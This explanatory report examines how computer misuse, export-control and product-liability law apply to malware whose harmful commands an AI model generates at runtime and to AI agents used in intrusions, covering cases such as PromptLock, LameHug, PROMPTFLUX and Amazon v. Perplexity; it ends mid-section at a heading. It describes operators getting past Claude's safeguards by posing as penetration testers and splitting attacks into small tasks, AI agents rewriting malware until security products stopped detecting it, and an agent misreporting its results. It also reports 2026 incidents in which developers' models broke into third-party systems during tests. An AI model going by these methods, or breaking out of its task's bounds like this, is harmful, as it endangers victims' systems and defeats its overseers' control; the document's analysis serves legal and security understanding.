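# Legal and regulatory treatment of software whose harmful behavior is generated at runtime

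## What it means for harmful behavior to be generated at runtime

Malicious software, or malware, is software written or adapted to damage computers, steal from them or spy on their users. For most of its history, malware either carried its harmful instructions or fetched them from a place where its author had left them. In 2025 security researchers began to find malware that instead carries a written request to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes the harmful commands while the malware is running on the victim's machine. That same year, a group of spies used an AI agent built for ordinary programming to do most of the work in an intrusion campaign.

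Three bodies of law bear on harmful software. Computer misuse law punishes people who break into or damage computers, export controls restrict the sale abroad of certain hacking products, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for finished programs, which an expert can open, describe and compare with a definition. The rules fit poorly when the harmful part of a program does not exist until it runs, and they fit even worse when the program is an agent that can do much of what a person can do at a keyboard. How far they still apply depends on the legal concept.

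### The ordinary case: a fixed payload

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. One part of the program starts it, another keeps it on the computer after a restart, and a third finds the documents and encrypts them. Security analysts call the part that does the damage the *payload*. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of program back to the AIDS Trojan of 1989. Later families added stronger encryption, the ability to spread by themselves, and threats to publish stolen files. Throughout this history, the attackers had the payload ready before the attack began.

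When a program's payload is fixed, an analyst can take it apart without running it and describe what it will do. An antivirus company can derive a *signature*, a pattern that identifies the program, and block every copy that matches. A prosecutor can call an expert to testify that one routine encrypts files, another displays a ransom demand, and both were on the defendant's laptop. The author's intent is also easy to infer from what the code does, since a ransom demand is almost always deliberate.

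Behavior *generated at runtime* is behavior that a program produces while it is running, usually with the help of an AI model, and that is absent from the program as shipped. The software that reaches the victim consists mostly of a component that sends text to a model, a component that executes whatever comes back, and the text itself, called a prompt. A legitimate coding assistant has the same components. An analyst who opens the file therefore finds a prompt and has to work out what a model would probably send in reply, which may change with the model, the machine and the day.

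### PromptLock, LameHug and PROMPTFLUX

The Slovak security company ESET (2025) found samples of a program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and named it PromptLock. ESET announced it on August 27, 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had not seen the program in any attack and correctly took it for a proof of concept or unfinished work. On September 3, ESET added a note that the academics behind *Ransomware 3.0* had contacted it. New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, confirmed in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that the program came from NYU.

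According to Raz and colleagues, the fixed part of the prototype consists of an interpreter for the scripting language Lua, encryption keys, a module for communicating with a model, and sets of prompts for four phases. In those phases the program surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, acts on them and writes the ransom note. The model writes all the malicious Lua code, which differs on every run, and the interpreter runs it straight from memory, so it need never be written to disk. The model also writes the note, which can refer to the victim's own files. A checking step reads each script's result and, if the script failed, sends corrections back to the model, so the program can recover from the model's mistakes without a human.

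Two of the authors' design choices matter for the law. First, they used models with *open weights*, whose parameters the developer has published for download and can no longer monitor or withdraw. The authors explain that commercial providers block requests about ransomware and suspend the accounts that send them. ESET's samples used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights model from OpenAI. Second, the authors phrased each task to look legitimate and never showed the model the whole plan, but used no special tricks to get around its training against harmful requests. The models still refused a few requests, including some to destroy data.

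Sources disagree about whether PromptLock could destroy files. ESET's researchers thought this ability was not yet implemented, while the paper lists destruction as one of three payloads, alongside encrypting files and copying them out. The accounts may concern different builds. To settle the point, an analyst would have to look for a prompt that asks for destruction, because the program contains no routine that destroys files. The experiment began with the attacker already inside the machine and modeled neither the break-in nor the ransom negotiation. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), classes it as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody was harmed.

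LameHug has been used in real attacks on Ukraine. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, received reports on July 10, 2025 of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025), and published its findings a week later in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The emails came from a compromised account and posed as messages from a ministry official. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary by CERT-UA's parent agency, links the attacks with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. Google's analysts, who call the same program PROMPTSTEAL and say they discovered it in June, name APT28 without that qualification. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes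 it as the first malware the analysts had seen query a language model in live operations.

The commands generated for LameHug were ones a competent administrator could have typed. The program, disguised as an image generator, sent fixed prompts to an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models, probably using stolen access credentials. The model returned one-line Windows commands to list the machine's hardware, processes and network connections, and to gather office documents from the usual folders. LameHug ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to a server the attackers controlled. It was espionage because of the disguise, the attackers' server and the people who sent the emails, all of which were fixed before the program ran.

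PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in early June 2025, was designed to use Google's Gemini model to disguise itself. It is a dropper, a program meant to install something on a machine and keep it there. Its code, a decoy installer and a Gemini credential were fixed. The generated part was to be a rewritten version of the program that antivirus software would not recognize. One variant was designed to rewrite the whole program every hour. The malware was unfinished. Its self-updating function was switched off in the samples, and Google's analysts found that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. They did not link it to any known group, though the file names suggested financially motivated attackers. Google shut down the associated accounts and other assets.

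### What the model contributes varies

A later example is HONESTCUE, which Google's analysts observed from September 2025. It prompts Gemini for the source code of a short program that downloads and runs a file, then compiles that code in memory. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, anyone who saw the prompt without its context would be unlikely to call it malicious. Software updaters routinely download and run files too. HONESTCUE is probably still a proof of concept, but it presents courts with an extreme version of the problem because both its machinery and its request can look innocent.

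PromptSpy, Android malware that ESET (2026) announced in February, uses a model to read the screen and work out which gestures will keep the app from closing. It spies through a conventional remote-control module. In the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the program's fixed prompt leaves the goal open and that a separate routine fills it in. The group concluded that the developers probably meant the program for many kinds of tasks.

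In *The Closed Quorum*, written for the security firm Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) analyzed CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that asks as many as four commercial models what to do next and carries out the action with the most votes. Its author gave it a limited menu of actions aimed at passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and it needs no human orders after installation. Much of the harmful code is in the file, but nobody wrote the sequence of actions in advance. Fetterman had no confirmation that anyone had deployed the program, and he could not watch it run from end to end because the public version held only placeholder credentials.

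The importance of these programs is easy to exaggerate. *AI Malware*, by the security company Recorded Future, argues that many programs presented as firsts are narrow demonstrations with little autonomy and unclear effect, and that public reporting shows no confirmed malware that carries its own model and runs it on the victim's computer. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise reported no technique that had transformed the threat. Of the programs above, only LameHug's use against real targets is well documented. There is stronger evidence of harm from agents.

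### An agent in place of a program

A *general-purpose agent* is an AI system that is not built for a single task and that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account.

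The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs. To get past Claude's training, they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defenses. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one illustration, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting the contents of a database, with five to twenty minutes of human attention.

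Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this share from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and it could see only what passed through its own model. The figure measures labor rather than control. By Anthropic's account, people approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter summary dated November 13, 2025, Anthropic put this at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The operators also had to check the AI's claims, because it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries.

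Almost nothing in the attackers' kit was malware in the traditional antivirus sense. They relied overwhelmingly on well-known open-source tools for *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Their own programming went into connecting those tools to the agent, a commercial programming assistant.

This way of working has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports it among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group, whose activity matches public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. The rewriting happened on the attackers' side, so the malware sent to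 each victim was conventional, fixed code. This shows that AI assistance is separate from runtime generation, and that an attacker can get most of the benefit of constantly changing code without generating it at runtime.

### What older programs already did

Malware that changes its appearance is decades old. A polymorphic virus encrypts its body with a new key each time it copies itself, and a small routine, which also varies, decrypts the body when the virus runs. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own instructions, replacing some with equivalents and reordering others. The behavior changes little in either case. Every copy of a polymorphic virus has the same payload once decrypted, and a metamorphic virus contains its own rewriting engine, which an expert can study. PROMPTFLUX belongs to this family, but it is new in that its rewriting engine runs on Google's servers.

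Downloaders are a closer comparison to PromptLock because they also arrive without a payload. A downloader contains little more than the code to fetch a file from a server the attacker controls and run it. Inspecting the downloader alone may reveal as little as inspecting PromptLock. But the file already exists, because somebody wrote or bought it, and investigators who seize the server or record the transfer will have a fixed payload to examine.

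PromptLock and LameHug differ from a downloader in two ways. First, no human wrote their commands, and no copy of the commands existed anywhere before the program ran. Second, the commands come from a general-purpose model whose developer took no part in the crime and offers it to millions of other people for other purposes, whereas a downloader's server belongs to the criminal or to somebody the criminal has hacked.

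The program's own code also determines less of its behavior than before. Machine code does the same thing each time under the same conditions, but the same prompt can yield working code, broken code or a refusal, and may yield something better next year. PROMPTFLUX requested the newest release of its chosen Gemini model, which kept it working when Google retired old versions but also meant that its abilities could change without any change to its own code. What such a program can do now depends partly on someone else's product, so it can no longer be fully determined on the day of sale.

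Whoever writes a polymorphic virus or a downloader decides what it will do to the victim, whereas an agent given a broad goal selects steps that the person who set the goal may not have foreseen.

Much of the evidence survives, however. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a talk by two researchers at the security company SentinelOne, explains that signatures fail against code that a model writes at runtime, but the prompts and access credentials inside the program remain fixed and searchable. The researchers searched a year of VirusTotal uploads and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different credentials for AI services. They then used a small language model to judge which prompts showed malicious intent, and discovered MalTerminal, which may be the earliest malware of this type. A prompt can even be more useful to an investigator than machine code, because its author describes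 in ordinary language what they want, but HONESTCUE shows the risk of relying on this.

### Four test cases

The first case is *prompt-only malware*, a malicious program that contains instructions to a model instead of attack code. This case is based on LameHug and PromptLock. The program's author clearly intends to cause harm or, as at New York University, to demonstrate it, but the harmful commands don't exist until the program runs on the victim's machine.

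In the second case, the *directed agent*, a person deliberately uses a general-purpose agent to attack someone, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The person is guilty and has a clear purpose, but the agent's maker built and sold it for lawful work.

An *undirected intrusion* occurs when an agent breaks into a third party's system without being asked to. The user may have set a harmless task, and the agent found that it could complete the task by breaking in. Such cases were hypothetical until the 2026 intrusions involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The harm may be the same as in a directed intrusion, even though nobody wanted it.

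The last case is the *security-testing agent*, which a company sells for authorized attacks on the customer's own systems but which others can misuse. Because the agent is designed and advertised to attack systems, only permission separates proper use from crime. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected Chinese group misusing two openly available tools of this type, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

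### Three bodies of law

Computer misuse law makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission (an *access offence*) and generally also to damage data or disrupt a system. Many countries add a *tool offence*, which covers making, supplying or possessing something meant for computer crime. The best-known statutes are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in the United Kingdom. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 commits its member states to broadly similar offences. Police and public prosecutors enforce these laws, although the American statute also lets some victims sue. Prosecutors have to prove both what the defendant did and the *mental element*, the state of mind that the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

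Export controls prohibit sending listed goods, software and technology abroad without a government license. They do not prohibit hacking, and an exporter can violate them even if nobody has attacked a computer. Since 2013 the lists have included products for creating, delivering or commanding *intrusion software*, which is roughly software specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections and then take data or run outside instructions. The states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses, agreed on that entry and put it into effect through their own laws. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licenses and pursues violations, and in the European Union, national authorities do so under a common regulation. Officials start from the item's technical description,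 then consider its destination, recipient and intended use.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay compensation when a defective product injures someone or damages certain kinds of property. A *defect* is a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect or that a reasonable design would provide. The injured person enforces the law by suing in a civil court. Under European Union rules, the claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, and a new directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software as a product. American product liability law is mostly state law, and courts there have been less consistent about software. The court examines the product and how its defect led to the damage. Whether the manufacturer intended harm does not affect whether the product was defective.

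An *intent-based rule* depends on what a maker, supplier or user meant or knew. A *capability-based rule* depends on what a system can do, or on a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of what anyone meant.

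## Access: who enters a computer when an AI agent does

The central hacking offence in the United States is section 1030(a)(2) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Almost any machine on the internet is protected, because the definition includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce. It is less obvious who accessed the computer when an AI agent is involved than when a person guesses a password, because one person may set the task while a company's model chooses the steps, and the traffic may come from someone else's machine.

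On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on this problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The dispute was about online shopping, but the court had to decide what it means to enter a computer, which also matters for espionage.

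### The rules on permission

"Whoever" covers companies as well as individuals. Someone acts "without authorization" by entering a computer with no right to be there, and "exceeds authorized access" by entering with permission and then obtaining information that the permission does not cover. The word "intentionally" adds a mental element, which raises separate problems when no person decided on the intrusion. The CFAA does not define "access", and for a long time this hardly mattered. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that defendants rarely denied accessing a computer and instead argued about whether they had permission.

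The Supreme Court narrowed the law on permission in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use, although his department forbade searches for such purposes. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It treated permission as a gate that is either up or down, so a person either can enter a given part of a system or cannot, whatever the motive. The justices did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

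The Ninth Circuit had taken a view more favorable to website owners in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that brought a person's social media accounts together. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power Ventures carried on. The court held that after Facebook's refusal, the company needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. If that rule applies to AI agents, a website owner can expose an agent's provider to liability under a hacking statute by sending the provider a letter telling it to stop.

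### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can search for and buy products on Amazon. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports how Perplexity described the process to the appeals court. The Assistant sends Perplexity's servers an encrypted screenshot of the browser window, or a copy of the page's code. The servers send back instructions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon.

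Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents openly. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites in a line of text called a user-agent string. A string that revealed the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to send one. In November, Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

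On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Users had let the Assistant into their password-protected accounts, but in her view their permission could not replace Amazon's. She delayed the order for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law reported, so it never took effect.

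The appeal judges recognized that the choice of analogy mattered a great deal. At the hearing in June, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. On this view, Perplexity is like a friend who borrows a key. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without anyone thinking that Apple has entered the store's computers.

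### Why the user was the one who entered

The three-judge panel set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith first reasoned that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers directly, because Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the Assistant on the user's computer and never with Amazon's servers.

The remaining possibility was that Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reprints the main passages. The judges reasoned that "whoever" refers to a person, citing a definition in federal criminal law that includes companies, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and so cannot commit the offence itself. Drawing on *Van Buren*, they took access to mean entering a computer system or a part of it, and concluded that the user had done so "with the help of the Assistant". Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities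 "by themselves" did not amount to entry.

The panel noted that the *Power Ventures* court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on permission. The facts also differed, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The panel found a partial parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant did more than collect data, but its maker's servers also had no direct contact with the website.

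Under the rule of lenity, doubt about the statute counted in Perplexity's favor, because judges read a truly ambiguous criminal statute against liability. The rule applies even in a lawsuit between companies, since the same words of the CFAA govern civil claims and prosecutions. The panel feared that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a federal crime. It also thought that liability here would take the statute far from its purpose of preventing hacking. Amazon's claim under the California law failed too. That law defines access more broadly and covers *causing* a computer to be accessed, but the panel again concluded that the user was the person responsible.

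The panel's weakest step is to conclude that the user entered the computer because the Assistant is a tool. If the Assistant is a tool, some person or company must have done the entering, but that doesn't show which one. The panel said that the Assistant relied on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers", so two parties were directing it. The panel seems to have chosen the user because of where the browser was located and because the user started the task and owned the account.

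### What remains open

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The panel left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers. It also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the Assistant does. In a footnote, the panel preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. Other federal appeals courts need not follow the decision.

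Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by a larger panel on August 18. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected its latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By then the case had returned to the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint there on September 21 that relied more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The access ruling rested on the record of how Perplexity's system worked, so if the accusation changes that record, the result might change too.

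Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and told Muse's users that using unauthorized agents violated the conditions they had accepted. A website can do this without relying on the CFAA, at least if it can recognize the agent. Amazon complained that Muse, too, did not identify itself.

### Where the provider becomes the actor

Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, raised two objections in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. One is that a provider that helps its users enough becomes the legally relevant actor, but the line where this happens is "undefined and currently invisible". He cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, which are murky, the brokers ran the software themselves,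 while RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman expects that courts drawing the line case by case will reach inconsistent results and that providers will spend a lot defending themselves.

Amazon's petition for rehearing shows how hard it can be to decide who entered. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's argument that a user may simply say "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's system picks Amazon, presents the stored password and clicks through the secured pages, so the user never chose to visit Amazon's store. The argument is a good one because the panel's description of a user who enters with some help fits a person who names the website, but fits less well the more that person leaves to the agent. Amazon's conclusion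 does not necessarily follow, though, because the user still asked for the paper towels, and the user's account and browser made the purchase possible.

Goldman's other objection is that if Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers, the users did, and Amazon can pursue them. Techdirt makes the same point and notes that a threatening letter may work even without a lawsuit. The panel wanted to keep shoppers from becoming accomplices, but it did so by making them the principal actors, so they now have to rely on the authorization element for protection. A customer with a valid password has permission to enter the account, and after *Van Buren* there is a strong argument that a rule against using AI agents restricts only the manner of entry. Amazon could still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

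### Whether a user's permission extends to the agent

Location is also a poor long-term test because many agents do not run on the user's computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, works from its own virtual computer. Two agents could make the same purchase for the same customer, one from the customer's computer and the other from its provider's, and only the second provider's machines would contact the store directly.

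Wu proposes that courts ask for whom the agent was acting. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to have the user's permission, wherever the software runs. A website could rebut the presumption by showing that the provider had used the session for its own ends, such as gathering data for another product. Wu draws this from the law of agency, under which a representative has authority only for the purpose for which it was granted. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, has defended a related test since 2016, under which a person who borrows a password has the account holder's permission only while acting as the account holder's agent. Wu's version is more generous to providers because the website would have to prove that the agent had acted outside the user's purpose.

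An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), supports this. Rimini used automated tools to download support materials for Oracle's customers in a way that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court found no violation of the California statute, because the customers were entitled to the materials. Wu would likewise treat Amazon's block as a restriction on which software a person who is allowed to enter may use. Amazon offers a feature that buys goods from other retailers' websites for its customers, so a rule that lets any website operator block any agent could cause problems for Amazon too.

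The case against the presumption begins with *Power Ventures*, which the panel did not overrule. If a provider does access a website, it still needs permission from both the user and the website's owner. There is also a practical reason to let the owner refuse, because an agent can act much faster than a customer and may store passwords, and a customer who accepts that risk accepts some of it on the website's behalf. Goldman grants that operators need the power to refuse access to stop hostile attacks, though he expects them to claim too much. The operator also cannot see what the user asked the agent to do. Wu replies that the operator can examine the agent's requests on its own servers and obtain the rest through litigation, but litigation is too slow to help much during an attack.

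The presumption seems sound for a shopper with an account, where the user can give the agent their own permission and the worst likely outcome is a commercial dispute. It is of little use in hacking cases, because a user who isn't allowed to enter a computer has no permission to give.

### Access in the four test cases

No court has applied the ruling to any of the four test cases, so what follows is inference.

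**Prompt-only malware.** The people who sent LameHug to Ukrainian officials clearly accessed the officials' computers without permission, since an official who opened the attachment did not agree to espionage. Yet LameHug worked from inside the victim's machine, so the attackers' computers may never have connected to it. Direct contact between servers therefore cannot be the whole test, because spies could then avoid liability by setting up their software the way Perplexity does.

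Robert Morris could not have relied on such a defense either. His program disrupted the early internet in 1988, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA even though the program spread from machine to machine by itself. Techdirt argues that Morris differs from Perplexity because no other person stood between him and the computers his program entered. The same is true of LameHug's operators. Hugging Face and Alibaba, which supplied the model, were further from the victims than Perplexity was from Amazon, because they provided text in answer to requests and did not make the program that acted on it. The researchers behind PromptLock committed no access offense if they ran it only on machines they were entitled to use.

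On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the operators who used Claude Code in the espionage campaign were the ones who entered the computers, because the panel attributed access to the person who directed the tool. It makes no difference that the agent did most of the tactical work, since a person can direct a lot of work in a few minutes.

Anthropic's position resembles Perplexity's. Claude Code ordinarily runs on the user's computer and exchanges text with Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic probably did not access the victims' systems. An agent that attacks from its provider's virtual computer would be a harder case, because the provider's machines would contact the victim. The provider could argue that the user was in control or that it never intended to enter, but it could not rely on the user's permission to enter, because the user had none.

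When a company has a security-testing agent attack its own systems, even *Power Ventures* presents no difficulty, because the company is both the user and the owner of the computers. But the company can authorize access only to its own systems, not to a supplier's network that the agent reaches by following a connection.

Misuse of a downloaded tool is also simple. The group that misused Hexstrike and Strix entered its targets' systems, and the tools' makers did not. But if a vendor ran the attack from its own servers for a customer who falsely claimed to own the target, the vendor's machines would have entered without the real owner's permission. The vendor's defense would then have to rest on its state of mind, because it honestly believed the customer owned the target.

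**Undirected intrusions.** In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during the companies' own tests. No customer had chosen the targets, and the models ran on machines the developers controlled.

The developer probably accessed the victim's computers in the statutory sense. If the agent is a tool, it cannot be the one that entered, and there was no outside user who could have. The developer set the task, supplied the model and ran the machines from which the agent reached the victim. It was both user and provider, so it lacks Perplexity's two best facts, a separate user and no direct contact with the website. Because "whoever" includes companies, it would not matter that no single employee carried out the intrusion. The lack of permission is even easier to establish, since the victim gave none and there was no account holder whose permission the developer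 could rely on.

The opposing argument is that no person accessed the victim's computers. The user in the Ninth Circuit case had asked for something on Amazon, whereas the developer's staff had not asked for anything on the victim's computers and may have believed that the agent could not reach them. A judge might conclude that a person must direct a tool at a system, at least in general terms, before the tool's entry counts as that person's act. The rule of lenity would support this argument.

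It is still the weaker one, because it uses the developer's lack of a plan to decide whether there was "access", when the statute already deals with that under the word "intentionally". Morris did not choose each computer his program entered either. Techdirt likewise thinks the ruling should not reassure OpenAI and Anthropic, since a company that configures an agent and lets it act on its own is in a different position from the maker of a shopper's browser.

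The answer changes if a customer gives an agent a harmless task on the customer's own computer and the agent breaks into a third party's system to complete it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning then suggests that the customer entered that system, because the customer started the task and the customer's machine made the connection. The customer would have entered without permission but also without knowing it, and to avoid guilt would have to argue that they lacked the required mental state.

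## Intent: hacking that no person decided on

To convict someone of hacking, a prosecutor has to prove both the access and what that person knew or wanted. The person's knowledge or intent is hard to prove when a customer's agent breaks in during a harmless task, or when a developer's models leave a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026.

Hacking statutes often punish damage that the defendant didn't intend, but they nearly always require that the defendant intended to gain access. This makes them hard to apply when an agent breaks into a system without anyone having decided that it should, even if someone was careless in starting it.

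### What a prosecutor has to prove

*Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020) counts seven categories of conduct that the CFAA prohibits. One of the two that matter most here, section 1030(a)(2), requires that the defendant *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorization. The 1984 statute used "knowingly", which Congress changed in 1986. The Senate committee behind the change explained that it wanted to exclude people who enter someone else's files by accident and to cover those whose conscious objective was to enter.

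Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences of causing damage, which the statute defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Subparagraph (A) covers a person who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage. It does not require unauthorized access, so it can cover someone who floods a website with traffic from outside. Subparagraph (B) covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. Subparagraph (C) covers the same kind of access when it causes damage and loss, even if the person neither intended them nor was reckless about them.

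In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows at the time that the access is unauthorized. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so somebody who sends out a program to break in wherever it can is guilty. Section 2 adds a heavier penalty if the person intends to commit a further serious offence, such as fraud. Section 3 covers a person who does an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorized, and who either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about it.

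| Offence | State of mind about the entry or act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Intent to access | None required |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A), damage by transmission | Knowledge of transmitting the code or command | Intent to damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intent to access | Recklessness |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intent to access | None required |
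| UK section 1, unauthorized access | Intent to secure access, knowing it is unauthorized | None required |
| UK section 2, access for a further crime | As for section 1 | Intent to commit or assist a serious offence |
| UK section 3, impairment | Knowledge that the act is unauthorized | Intent or recklessness |

A person is reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason. In all seven offences, recklessness can satisfy only the requirement about harm, so a prosecutor cannot use any of them to convict someone who was merely reckless about whether a break-in would happen.

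Justice Department policy also requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The policy is internal guidance that the department could change, and it does not bind a company that sues under the CFAA.

### Robert Morris and his worm

*United States v. Morris* is the closest precedent, because there too a program broke into computers by itself. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to show that security on the early internet was poor. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Morris wanted his to spread widely without attracting attention, so he made it check whether a machine already had a copy. In case administrators faked the answer, he also made it install itself one time in seven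 even when the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities slowed down or crashed.

The damage provision at that time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and prevented others from using them, if the loss was $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both parts, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their machines. In 1991 the federal appeals court in New York disagreed, because the 1984 statute had repeated the state-of-mind requirement before the part about harm and Congress had dropped the repetition in 1986. The government therefore had to prove that he intended the access, but not that he intended the damage.

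The Morris case partly helps a prosecutor of an AI company, because Morris was guilty even though his worm traveled without further direction and he chose none of its individual victims. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the case for this reason. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a car owner's claim proceed because he had adequately alleged that Porsche intentionally accessed his vehicle, even though nobody wanted the damage done by the software update it sent.

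Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and gave it several ways to do so, including guessing passwords. Porsche chose to send its update to its customers' cars. Both entries were deliberate, and only the consequences were unexpected. When a model gets out of a test that its developer meant it to stay inside, the developer did not intend even the entry, and nothing in *Morris* substitutes for that missing intent.

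### What OpenAI's staff asked for

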